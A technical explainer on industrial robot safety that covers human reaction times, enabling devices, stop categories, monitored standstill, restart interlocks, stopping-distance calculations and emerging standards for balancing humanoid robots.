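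According to KAN, any portable station that can start the robot needs an emergency stop and an enabling device, even if the station is a tablet or smartphone. A tablet that only displays data is exempt, and ISO doesn't count it as a control station. A factory that starts with a monitoring app and later adds a "jog" button may not realize that the tablet now needs both devices.

### How quickly people react to unexpected motion

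An enabling device is useful only if the person notices that something is wrong and reacts before the arm reaches them. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, divided the time to stop a robot into five parts. Three depend on the person (perception, decision and hand movement) and two on the machine (controller delay and braking time).

Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, called the 250 mm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and reported that members of the committees responsible for it agreed. The American testing company Underwriters Laboratories had drafted a lower limit of six inches (about 150 mm) per second, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. Japanese guidance recommended 140 mm/s, apparently the only limit that came from an experiment.

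In that Japanese experiment, by Sugimoto and colleagues in 1984, eleven people each pressed a pendant button to raise a robot arm. The arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. Two standard deviations above the average is 1.42 seconds, which should cover nearly everyone. At 140 mm/s the arm travels 199 mm in that time, just short of the 200 to 300 mm that the researchers expected between the arm and a person's face during teaching.

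Accounts of the experiment differ on how people stopped the robot arm. Helander and Karwan's report says that people released a button they were already holding. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, a conference paper from the same year (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), says that people pushed a stop button. If the report is right, the figures apply well to an enabling device. If the paper is right, the figures include the time to reach for a button, and someone holding an enabling device should stop the arm sooner.

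*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured how long operators take to reach an emergency stop. Twelve men watched a robot with one hand resting on a touch pad and hit the pendant's emergency stop when the arm moved erratically. Moving the hand from the pad to the button took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. Large buttons on the front of the pendant were quickest to reach. Most of the delay came before the hand moved. At 250 mm/s, the arm travels 28 to 42 mm during the reach, so eliminating the reach is a real but modest gain.

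Helander, Karwan and Etherton also ran a pilot experiment. Nine men watched an arm move back and forth between two points and hit a large button whenever it overshot. At 150 mm/s they took about 0.40 seconds to respond, and the arm overshot by 60 mm. At 250 mm/s they took about 0.31 seconds, and at 450 mm/s about 0.25 seconds, with an overshoot of 109 mm. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overshoot because people noticed the faster movement sooner.

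These times are probably close to the best people can do, because the men had practised, knew that overshoots would happen and had no other task. A technician in the example cell is also looking at the gripper, reading the pendant and thinking about the next position.

The following distances allow only for the human delay:

| Time before the person acts | At 140 mm/s | At 250 mm/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
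| 0.31 s (average of Helander and colleagues at 250 mm/s) | 43 mm | 78 mm | 310 mm |
| 0.53 s (average in the Japanese experiment) | 74 mm | 133 mm | 530 mm |
| 1.42 s (two standard deviations above that average) | 199 mm | 355 mm | 1,420 mm |

Suppose the technician's face is 300 mm from the gripper. At the reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the gripper reaches it in 1.2 seconds. Someone with the average Japanese reaction time acts with 167 mm to spare, but someone with a slow reaction time is hit before they act. At 1 m/s, even the average person acts too late. The arm also needs time to stop, and each extra tenth of a second before it starts braking adds 25 mm of travel at the reduced speed and 100 mm at 1 m/s.

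Working conditions also affect how far a robot travels before a person responds to an unexpected movement. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot travelled further if they had a more demanding task, if the movement began at the edge of their vision, or if the light was very dim (10 lux). Above 100 lux, more light made no difference. Beauchamp recommended a maximum speed of 170 mm/s near robots without dead-man switches (an older name for switches that stop a machine when the person lets go). This doesn't directly contradict ISO's 250 mm/s limit, because ISO requires an enabling device for teaching.

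All of these experiments assume that the person eventually notices the movement. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots*, a conference paper from the same period, suggested that the main problem might be whether people detect it at all. Helander and colleagues included this possibility in their model, in which a person can be injured by responding late or by wrongly deciding that the movement is harmless. They expected more wrong decisions where a false alarm has serious consequences. A technician who has to restart the whole line after every unnecessary stop will wait a little longer to be sure the movement is dangerous.

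People can also be tempted to come closer when a robot moves slowly. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked students to stand at the closest distance they considered safe as a robot arm approached. At 460 mm/s the median distance was 195 mm, which the arm covers in 0.42 seconds. At 140 mm/s it was only 13 mm, or 0.09 seconds, so the slower arm left them much less time to react. The exact distances mean little, because students in a laboratory may trust the experimenter to keep them safe, but a lower speed limit doesn't help if people move so close that they lose the extra time it would give them.

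Little evidence supports a limit that applies to robots worldwide. Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995) found only 11 studies of human performance with robots for their *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*. Most of the experiments above had about a dozen participants or fewer, often young men. Some recent work is larger but on a different question. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025) had 56 people work with a robot arm in virtual reality. Faster movement made participants more surprised and afraid, and speed affected these ratings more than it affected their behavior or performance. These findings are useful for designing comfortable work, but they can't replace a measurement of how long people take to stop a robot.

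On the available figures, an alert person holding an enabling device has a reasonable chance of reacting in time at 250 mm/s, but reaction time alone doesn't make that speed safe. A slow arm also hits less hard. In the example cell, the 25 kg of arm and part have 0.8 joules of kinetic energy at 250 mm/s, a sixteenth of the figure at 1.0 m/s. DGUV accordingly considers bumping the main risk at this speed and advises going slower where the arm could crush or shear. In the example cell, the obvious place for a lower limit is inside the mill, where the technician has no room to step back, and 140 mm/s would be easy to justify there.

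### One station in control

KAN reports that only one control station may be active at a time, including stations for remote access. ISO lists this "single-point-of-control" among the safety functions in Part 1, so a convention among the staff is not enough. Suppose a technician is teaching inside the cell while an engineer at the robot's supplier is connected over the network to investigate a fault. If both could move the arm, the technician's pendant would offer little protection against the engineer's commands.

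Local control has priority. Under the 2011 edition, once someone had put the robot under local pendant control, no other source could start it or change which station was in control. The remote engineer in the example therefore has to wait until the technician gives up control at the cell. The Machinery Directive also requires that using one control position prevents the use of the others, but it exempts stop controls and emergency stops, since an extra person who can stop the arm does no harm.

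If a wired pendant's cable breaks, a circuit opens and the robot stops, but a cableless pendant relies on a radio link, which can fade, suffer interference or connect to the wrong machine. Part 1 now refers to IEC 62745, a standard for cableless controls, which requires the machine to stop if it no longer receives a valid signal. The delay before it stops matters because an arm moving at 250 mm/s would travel 125 mm if the controller waited half a second after the link failed.

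People also need to know which pendant is connected, because the red emergency-stop button on a disconnected one does nothing, and someone could lose vital seconds pressing it. DGUV wants disconnected pendants stored where nobody can use their stop buttons by mistake. Unplugging a wired pendant normally halts the whole system, so factories that share one pendant between robots install a temporary bypass. DGUV warns that the bypass button could stick, or that someone might jam it for convenience, and recommends a timer that ends the bypass after a few minutes.

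When the technician has finished, someone has to reset the safeguards before automatic running can resume. The reset button should be outside the safeguarded space, where the person pressing it can see the whole space, because the gate switch can't detect whether a colleague is still behind the mill. Similarly, the Directive says that before starting a machine, the operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent a start while anyone is.

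If the mill blocks the view in the example cell, the integrator can move the reset button or add a scanner that covers the blind area. Another common solution is a second button inside the cell. The technician checks behind the mill, presses the inner button on the way out, and then has a short time to leave and press the outer one. A remote engineer with one fixed camera is poorly placed to reset anything, because the picture may look empty only because the camera is pointing the wrong way.

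### Why a watching person doesn't count in automatic mode

The table of modes lists no task for the person in automatic mode. The safeguards must be closed or active, and no rule lets the integrator leave the gate open because somebody will be watching. In manual mode, the gate may be open because a trained person is holding an enabling device and the speed is low. High-speed observation with some protective devices switched off came closest to letting a person's attention replace a safeguard at production speed, but the revision removed it.

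The reaction times make this policy sensible. If a supervisor at the control desk takes 0.53 seconds to hit a button, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 530 mm before it begins to stop. A light curtain that responds in 0.03 seconds reduces this to 30 mm, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The supervisor would also have to predict what the arm will do next. Helander and Karwan list five reasons why a robot may stand still, including an emergency stop, a condition in the software and the end of the job, and note that even experienced operators find them hard to tell apart.

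The standards for automatic running still involve human attention in three places, none of which undermines this conclusion. An emergency stop needs someone to press it, but it is only a backup. The reset depends on a person looking into the cell, but the robot is stationary then. In the risk graph, a person's chance of avoiding harm can lower the required performance level.

This last point matters at the example bench, where PL d is enough only if the worker can pull a hand away from the slowed arm, which depends on the worker's own attention rather than a supervisor's. If the worker usually looks at a gauge while reaching for the part, Beauchamp's results on demanding tasks and peripheral vision suggest that the integrator should reconsider PL d.

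### Hand-guided control

Hand-guided control (HGC), in which a worker steers the arm during production, suits loads that are too heavy to lift and positions that are hard to program. In the example cell, the bench worker could guide each part into a tight measuring fixture, feeling for the fit while the arm carries the weight. Dragging an arm to teach it positions looks much the same, but it is programming, so the rules for manual mode apply.

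The earlier texts, ISO/TS 15066 and the 2011 editions, describe the arrangement in most detail. The guiding device sits at or near the gripper, so the worker looks at the place where the part could trap a finger. It has an emergency stop and an enabling device, and the integrator may omit the enabling device only if the robot's design or other safety functions limit the risk enough. The worker must be able to see the whole shared space, and anyone else who enters it needs separate protection.

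The earlier texts set no universal speed limit for hand guiding. The integrator chooses one in the risk assessment, and a safety function enforces it. The 250 mm/s limit of manual mode is a natural starting point, but the fixture in the example requires a lower speed. At 250 mm/s, a part 50 mm from the fixture reaches it in 0.2 seconds, less than the average reaction time in any of the experiments above. At 50 mm/s, it takes one second. The integrator could allow the higher speed across the open bench and the lower one near the fixture, provided the safety function also monitors the arm's position.

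The riskiest moments are the changes between automatic running and hand guiding, because the arm passes from one source of commands to another while a person is close by. The sequence in ISO/TS 15066 goes as follows for the example:

1. The arm brings the part to the handover position and stops there in monitored standstill.
2. The worker steps into the shared space and takes hold of the guiding device.
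3. Squeezing the enabling device ends the standstill, and the arm follows the worker's hand.
4. When the worker lets go, the arm stops and monitored standstill begins again.
5. The worker leaves the shared space, and only then can automatic running resume.

A protective stop occurs if the worker steps in before the arm reaches the handover position. Letting go must not by itself send the arm back to work, since people also let go when they slip, sneeze or burn themselves on a hot part. The arm may resume work only when there is other evidence that the worker has left, such as a clear light curtain followed by a deliberate command.

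Hand-guided control (HGC) gives a person more influence over the robot than any other form of production work. The worker decides where the part goes, but the integrator still can't count on the worker to keep the speed down or remember the sequence, so safety functions limit the speed and enforce the sequence.

### Supervision from a distance

Remote control of a fixed arm follows the rules on single control and local priority described above. From January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will also require autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This requirement doesn't apply to the example arm on its fixed base, but it could apply if the owner mounted the arm on a driverless cart. ISO 10218 would then give the integrator little guidance on the driving. KAN noted that its final drafts didn't support certain requirements for autonomous mobile machinery.

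The Regulation defines autonomous operation as a mode in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction by an operator. The supervisor watches from a distance, and not all the time. When the function is active, the supervisor must receive:

- a full and accurate view of the machine's operation, its movement and its safe positioning in the area where it travels and works;
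- an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation has arisen or is about to arise and needs the supervisor to intervene.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands are available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through something like a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The supervisor therefore can't switch off a scanner that keeps stopping the machine and then drive the machine through by remote control. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

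The Regulation allows supervision to be intermittent, but the supervisor is also expected to have a full view and respond to alerts about impending danger, which is hard to reconcile with intermittent attention. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to find the right screen and work out what is happening, a cart moving at 1 m/s travels ten metres in that time. It is reasonable to alert the supervisor to sort out a blocked route, but the cart has to deal with a pedestrian by itself. On this reading, the Regulation is consistent with ISO's treatment of automatic mode, since the machine's own safety functions protect people and the supervisor helps with the remaining problems.

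The Regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. Researchers in human–robot interaction use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a robot can work without help divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If a cart runs for 20 minutes between problems and each problem takes two minutes to solve, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 carts.

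That figure is too optimistic because it assumes only one cart needs help at a time. If problems arise at random in a fleet of 11, the supervisor will already be busy at least 61% of the time when a cart needs help. With four carts, this still happens about 25% of the time. Fan-out also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to remember what a particular cart was doing.

*How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009) found a limit in roughly the same range. Participants directed 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots through a damaged building and searched their camera pictures for victims. Overall performance improved between 4 and 8 robots and got worse between 8 and 12. With each increase, workload rose and each robot achieved less. The participants had to plan routes as well as search, so a supervisor who only answers alerts could probably manage more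 machines. But they were busy throughout a short session, whereas a factory supervisor may sit through hours of normal running before an important alert.

An integrator planning for one supervisor and several carts should therefore estimate how often the carts will call and how long each call will take. The integrator should also check that every cart can wait in a safe state without blocking an emergency exit or a colleague's path. Even with only four carts, about a quarter of calls would have to wait.

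## Stopping a robot and keeping it stopped

In the example cell, opening the gate, letting go of the enabling device or pressing the red button on the pendant stops the arm. These stops look alike from outside the fence, but they can leave the motors, the gripper and the neighbouring machines in different states, and the arm returns to work differently after each. If the integrator confuses them, the arm may restart with someone still inside, or drop its part when somebody presses the button.

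### Emergency, protective and normal stops

Besides emergency and protective stops, the 2025 editions call for a normal stop for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Normal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person presses a button | A gate switch, light curtain, released enabling device or similar | A person ends ordinary work |
| What must cease | All hazardous functions of the machine | The hazardous functions that the protective device covers | The whole machine, safely |
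| Motor power afterward | Off | Off, or on with monitored standstill | Off |
| Return to work | Release the button, then give a separate start command | Restore the safeguard, reset it if necessary, restart | Ordinary start command |

The entries for what an emergency or protective stop must halt come from Umbreit's extract of Part 2 for IBF Solutions. The normal-stop column follows the Machinery Directive, which requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and then cuts the energy to its motors and cylinders.

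A protective stop can shut down less of the machinery than an emergency stop because the integrator knows in advance which hazard the safeguard protects against. For example, if a robot loads a mill inside a fenced cell, opening the gate stops the robot arm, but the mill can finish its cut because its own closed door keeps people away from the cutter. An emergency stop has to stop both machines, because the person pressing the button may be reacting to anything from a trapped hand to smoke and has no time to choose what to stop.

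The gate stop is typically active only in automatic mode, and the enabling device's stop only in manual mode, according to OPC Foundation's *ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, part of a specification for exchanging data with robots. The emergency stop works in both modes, as ABB notes in the manual for one of its arms. DGUV therefore wants the robot to have separate physical inputs for protective and emergency stops. Switching to manual can then disable the gate stop without disabling the emergency stop.

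Umbreit expects the normal stop to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop button is the quickest way to shut the robot down, people will use it at the end of every shift. This can wear the brakes and halt neighbouring machines in the middle of a cut, and colleagues get used to seeing the button pressed when nothing is wrong. A normal stop should also shut the robot down without unintentionally releasing its load.

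### Why an emergency stop can't replace a safeguard

In its *Safety manual for robot*, ABB describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it instead of safeguards. At the average reaction time from the Japanese experiment, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels about half a metre before anyone presses the button. A technician whose arm is trapped may be unable to reach the button, and if they are working alone, nobody else can press it.

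More reliable electronics don't ensure that someone presses the emergency stop in time. For one Doosan arm, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop. By these figures, which cover only the equipment, the emergency stop is nearly 14 times less likely to fail in any given hour.

The buttons still have to be easy to reach. According to the switch maker IDEC, they should be between 0.6 and 1.7 m above the floor or platform, and directly accessible to the operator and anyone else who might need them. DGUV requires at least one at each place of operation. In the example cell, that means the pendant and the bench. Another would be useful behind the mill, where a technician might be clearing a jam without the pendant.

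An emergency stop can leave the control cabinet live, so an electrician has to switch off the main isolator and lock it before replacing a motor cable. DGUV reserves the term "emergency off" for disconnecting the electricity supply.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power. These stop categories are unrelated to the categories in ISO 13849-1, which describe redundancy and testing.

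| Stop category | What happens | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes off at once and the brakes clamp | It works even if the controller has failed | The arm may leave its path, and the brakes have to absorb its energy |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then power goes off and the brakes clamp | The arm keeps to its path | The arm may not slow down if the controller or a motor drive has failed |
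| 2 | The motors slow the arm and then hold it still with the power on | Work can resume quickly and the arm doesn't sag | A fault can move the arm while someone is beside it |

Springs close the brakes on a typical robot arm. Electric current holds the brakes open, so they close when the power fails. This makes a category 0 stop the natural choice when the controller can't be trusted.

The drawback is that each joint may brake as fast as it can, independently of the others, as the robot maker Elite explains in its *Glossaries*. If the example arm is backing out through the mill door and its shoulder stops before its elbow, the gripper swings sideways into the door frame, or into a hand that was clear of the programmed path.

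In a category 1 stop, the joints slow down together. Elite's arm switches off the power when it comes to rest or after one second. The time limit matters because a faulty controller might never bring the arm to rest. But if the example arm were moving at 1.0 m/s and failed to slow at all, it would travel 1 m before the power went off and another 0.15 m while braking. A safety function can shorten this distance by checking that the speed is falling as it should and cutting the power early if it isn't. DGUV includes such "safe deceleration ramps" among the functions that most robot manufacturers provide.

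Manufacturers can combine the two categories. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, the emergency stop on its arms is normally category 1, so the arm keeps to its path as it stops. For most faults that the system detects in the emergency stop function, the stop becomes category 0 and the brakes halt the arm.

Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1. For a protective stop, DGUV also accepts category 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill.

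### Monitored standstill

After a category 2 stop, the example arm's motors continue to apply just enough torque to hold it up. A monitored standstill function compares the joint positions with those at which the arm stopped. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, the function cuts the power and the brakes engage.

This doesn't guarantee that the arm stays completely still. Suppose the tolerance is 2 mm, and a fault makes the motors accelerate the gripper at 5 m/s². The gripper passes the tolerance after 0.03 seconds. Braking starts 0.1 seconds later, when the gripper has moved 41 mm and is travelling at 0.64 m/s. Stopping at the arm's usual braking rate takes another 62 mm. A fault could therefore move the gripper about 100 mm, enough to trap a hand against the bench. This fault is severe and the function makes it much less harmful, but someone who needs to put their head between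 the arm and the mill should have the power off.

ISO/TS 15066 classed this kind of stop as a method of collaboration. At the example bench, the worker could step in once the arm had stopped with a part, take the part and leave, and the arm could then resume without a separate start command. Since 2025, monitored standstill has been a general safety function, so it can be used in any task that requires a powered robot to stay still, including loading by hand and the changeover to hand guiding.

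The Machinery Directive uses the term "operational stop" for a stop that leaves the power on, and requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop. A table in CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, matches each legal requirement to clauses of the standard, and it matches the operational stop to the clause on protective stops. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots*, a 2020 draft of Part 2, had already listed category 2 stopping among the subjects under revision.

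Monitored standstill suits short, frequent visits. If the worker takes a part every four minutes, switching the motors off and on each time would waste time and wear out the brakes and contactors. Monitored standstill is no substitute for shutting the robot down and locking it out when a technician clears a jam, because the technician may lean into the mill for several minutes and put tools or hands where the arm would trap them. In the deaths that Layne described, no robot had been properly shut down and locked out.

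### Preventing an unexpected restart

A restart interlock keeps the machine stopped after the reason for the stop has gone. At the gate of the example cell it works like this:

1. The technician opens the gate, which triggers a protective stop.
2. The technician comes out and closes the gate. The switch signals that it is closed, but the arm stays still.
3. After checking from outside that the cell is empty, the technician presses the reset button. This clears the interlock but must not move the arm.
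4. A separate start command resumes the program.

The safety controller acts when the operator releases the reset button, not when they press it. If the button is stuck or taped down, the interlock stays in place.

At the bench, the integrator can leave out the manual reset if the opening is too small for anyone to climb through and stand behind the light curtain. Once the worker withdraws both hands, nobody is inside, so the arm can resume by itself.

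An emergency stop button latches when someone presses it. DGUV requires that releasing the button doesn't restart the system, and that a person has to restart it with another control. Techman tells users to wait until the robot has stopped moving and then check that no danger remains before they release the button. If someone releases it without checking, such as a passer-by who sees no reason for it to be pressed, the separate control keeps that action alone from starting the arm.

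The same precautions apply after a power cut. Under the Machinery Directive, the return of power must not start a machine unexpectedly. People may well walk into the cell during an outage to see what has happened, so the arm must not resume its program when the power returns.

Hartmann and colleagues list the start and restart interlock and reset among the new safety functions in Part 1, and both parts now have an annex on how to implement them. The interlock works only after something triggers it, so it does not protect a technician who reaches a sensor through a gap in the fence.

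### Stopping several machines together

The span of control of a stop is the set of machines it affects. In Part 2, ISO (2025) has separate clauses on the span of an emergency stop, associated equipment and adjacent cells. When machines work together, the Machinery Directive requires their stop controls to stop all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous.

In the example cell, an emergency stop at the bench should stop the mill as well as the arm, because the arm may be holding a part close to the cutter. A conveyor that brings castings to the mill probably needs to stop too, or castings will pile up and fall off the end. The gripper should keep holding its part, since letting go would create a new hazard.

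Making every button stop every machine would be simple, but a worker who isn't sure that something is wrong might hesitate to press one. In a row of six such cells that each take ten minutes to restart, pressing any button would lose an hour of production in total. If each button stops only one cell, a worker in a hurry may press the wrong one while the dangerous machine keeps running. A reasonable compromise is for each button to stop the machines that a person standing there can see and reach, with clear labels where this isn't obvious. If the arms of two cells can reach into each other's space, one button should stop both.

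A gate's protective stop must cover every danger that someone can reach through the gate, including an arm in the neighbouring cell that swings over the fence. For larger groups of linked machines, ISO's 2020 draft of Part 2 refers to ISO 11161, the standard on integrated manufacturing systems.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

DGUV divides the stopping time into reaction time and braking time. During the reaction time, the signal travels to the controller, the controller processes it, and the relays, contactors and brakes respond. The reaction time is almost the same at every stop, while the braking time varies with speed, load and how far the arm is extended.

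The example arm has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so at 1.0 m/s it travels 0.10 m before it starts to slow down. It then brakes for 0.3 seconds. If it slows evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it travels another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m. In total, the arm takes 0.4 seconds and 0.25 m to stop.

A simple model that treats the arm and its part as a single 25 kg mass moving in a straight line can show the effect of a change of load. Slowing this mass from 1.0 m/s to rest in 0.3 seconds requires a deceleration of 3.33 m/s², and so a force of 25 × 3.33 = 83 newtons. The table below uses this force except where the brakes are worn.

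| Condition | Braking time | Braking distance | Total time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 5 kg part, 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 150 mm | 0.40 s | 250 mm |
| Empty gripper | 0.24 s | 120 mm | 0.34 s | 220 mm |
| 10 kg part | 0.36 s | 180 mm | 0.46 s | 280 mm |
| 5 kg part, brakes 20% weaker | 0.38 s | 188 mm | 0.48 s | 288 mm |
| 10 kg part, brakes 20% weaker | 0.45 s | 225 mm | 0.55 s | 325 mm |
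| 5 kg part, 0.25 m/s | 0.08 s | 9 mm | 0.18 s | 34 mm |

At full speed, most of the stopping distance comes from braking, but at 0.25 m/s nearly three-quarters of it comes from the reaction time. Faster electronics would therefore shorten the stopping distance near the bench, while better brakes would hardly help.

Reach affects stopping more than the straight-line calculation suggests. When the arm turns about its base, the part's resistance to slowing increases with the square of its distance from the axis. A part held 1.0 m out is four times as hard for the base joint to stop as the same part held 0.5 m out and turning at the same rate. Each degree of overrun also moves the part at 1.0 m twice as far.

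Brake wear, temperature and dirt affect the stopping distance in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, DGUV explains, the motors slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterward. If the factory checks the example arm every year with a category 1 stop, it could therefore measure 0.25 m each time while the brakes deteriorate. The longer distance would appear only when a fault forced a category 0 stop, so the maintenance plan should include a separate brake test.

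#### Measuring the distance

Under the 2011 edition, manufacturers had to publish stopping times and distances for the three axes with the largest movements. They gave values for category 0 stops at maximum speed, load and reach, and for category 1 stops at 33, 66 and 100% of each maximum. Testing every category 1 combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 stops per axis, or 81 for three axes. The 2025 edition extends the measurements to category 2 stops, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

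An integrator whose case falls between the published values can use the next one up. If the example arm can carry 10 kg, its 5 kg part is half the maximum load. The 33% figure would be too short, so the integrator can use the 66% figure, which is conservative.

DGUV treats the manufacturer's stopping times and distances as standard values that the integrator must validate on the finished system, and the manufacturer must explain how to measure them there. Some robots can record a stop and show the time and distance on the pendant. Others need an instrument, such as a laser that tracks the arm. The integrator can also use a light beam and a measuring tape. The arm breaks the beam at full speed, which triggers the stop, and someone measures how far past the beam it came to rest. The integrator should test with the heaviest part and the longest reach that the program uses.

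#### Limiting the distance

Hartmann and colleagues report that the measurement annex now applies only to robots without a function that limits stopping time or distance. If a robot has such a function, the integrator sets a maximum stopping time or distance, and the robot keeps its speed low enough to stop within it.

Suppose the integrator sets the maximum stopping distance of the example arm to 0.20 m. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the arm travels 0.1*v* metres during the reaction time and 0.15*v*² metres while braking. These distances add up to 0.20 m at 0.87 m/s, so the arm may go no faster than that. With a 10 kg part, the braking distance becomes 0.18*v*² metres and the maximum allowed speed falls to 0.81 m/s.

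This saves the integrator from assuming the worst case for every movement, but it depends on the right settings, and the load setting has to be changed whenever the part changes. If someone enters 5 kg for a part that weighs 10 kg, the arm will run at 0.87 m/s and take about 0.22 m to stop, so the scanner or light curtain will be about 20 mm too close.

### When cutting the power creates a hazard

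A fixed arm moving horizontally is usually safest with its power off and brakes on. A vertical axis, however, can fall before the brakes clamp. If they take 0.05 seconds to clamp after the motors lose power, a freely falling axis drops ½ × 9.8 × 0.05² = 0.012 m, or 12 mm. At 0.1 seconds, it drops 49 mm. Friction in the gears reduces these distances, but a 12 mm drop is enough to crush a fingertip under the gripper. In a category 1 stop, the controller can avoid this drop by clamping the brakes before it switches off the motors.

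According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new Part 1 requires the manufacturer to ensure that the arm stays in a safe position if the power fails. Part 2 adds requirements for vertical transfer components, with separate clauses on falling and crushing.

Stopping the robot doesn't free someone the arm has already pinned, because the brakes hold the arm in place. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore cover moving the robot without drive power, usually by releasing the brakes by hand. This can make things worse if the arm is above the person, because a good share of its weight comes down when the brakes open. In the example cell, the arm and part together weigh 25 × 9.8 = 245 newtons. Rescuers need to support the arm first, and they should have practised this so that they don't have to consult the handbook while someone is trapped.

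When the power is cut, an electromagnetic gripper drops its part, and a vacuum gripper loses its hold as air leaks in. The Machinery Directive requires that a power failure not cause a machine to drop or throw a piece it is holding, so designers use springs that keep the gripper's fingers closed, valves that trap the air, or a reserve of vacuum. But a gripper that stays closed may be holding someone's finger, so people need a way to open it by hand.

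Hard braking can also loosen the gripper's hold on the part. At the example arm's normal deceleration of 3.33 m/s², the 5 kg part pulls sideways on the gripper with 17 newtons. If a category 0 stop slowed it at 15 m/s², the pull would be 75 newtons, more than the part's weight of 49 newtons. The integrator should test the grip with the hardest stop the arm can make, because a gripper that holds the part in normal production may throw it during an emergency stop.

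### Robots that fall when they lose power

A robot that balances on legs or wheels can't be made safe by cutting its power, as a fixed arm can. Its motors keep it upright, and without power it may fall on someone.

If a humanoid robot 1.7 m tall with a mass of 70 kg fell like a rigid rod tipping over at its feet, its centre of mass would drop 0.85 m. The fall would release 70 × 9.8 × 0.85 = 583 joules, about 47 times the kinetic energy of the example arm at full speed, and the top of the rod would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) = 7.1 m/s. Starting at rest with a lean of five degrees, the robot would take about 1.2 seconds to fall, so a bystander who needs 0.53 seconds to react would have less than 0.7 seconds left to get clear. A real robot's knees would probably fold and bring it down closer to its feet, so these figures only indicate the scale.

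#### The ISO 25785-1 project

When experts proposed a standard for these machines, none existed or was in development. According to the proposal to ISO, the standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes them. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings.

The new project is ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, said at a conference in Korea that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, because such robots have different numbers of arms, legs and wheels. The working group so defined its subject by the need for active balance (ZDNet Korea, 2026). According to ISO, the standard covers robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. It excludes machines that people wear or ride, and those whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.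 A separate Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into applications.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, a 36-month schedule that Franklin called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part by early 2026. ISO had a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 the committee was reviewing a full draft (stage 30.20). Once the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft International Standard and later the final draft (ISO monthly update, 2026). A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

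China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to make more than 100,000 over the full year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Many will never work in a factory, but those that do may be several years old when the standard is published.

#### Ways to stop a balancing robot

A balancing robot could stop walking and stay upright under power, much as a fixed arm stays powered in a category 2 stop. The robot would stop quickly and be ready to continue. However, it has to keep shifting its weight to balance, and it may need to take a step if someone bumps into it. A standstill monitor with a tolerance of a few millimetres would soon detect this movement and cut the power, causing the fall that the stop was meant to avoid.

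The robot could also sit, kneel or crouch before the power goes off, as in a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics' control software for its four-legged robot Spot, for example, offers both an immediate power cut and a stop that first settles the robot on the ground. If sitting down takes two seconds, five times as long as the example arm needs for a complete stop, the robot has to start sitting down while people are further away.

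If a fall is unavoidable, the robot might steer the fall toward an empty space or bend its joints to soften the impact. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE humanoid study group has called for measures of stability, test methods and safety standards that cover how robots respond to a fall. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and identified a recent trend toward control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls, but found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. For protecting people, the important result of a fall test is what the robot hits and how hard, because a robot that throws out an arm to save its head may strike a person beside it.

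#### If the controller has failed

A controlled descent requires working sensors, motors, software and battery, and a failure in any of them may be the reason for stopping. The fixed arms from Elite and Techman avoid this problem because their brakes can stop them when the controller fails, but a humanoid that relied on brakes in the same way would collapse.

How serious this is depends on why the robot is stopping. If a scanner detects someone approaching, the robot is probably working normally and can sit down as planned. If a joint has broken or the software is sending erratic commands, trying to sit down may prolong the danger. A person who presses the emergency stop may not know which of these has happened, so no single fixed response to the button is right in every case.

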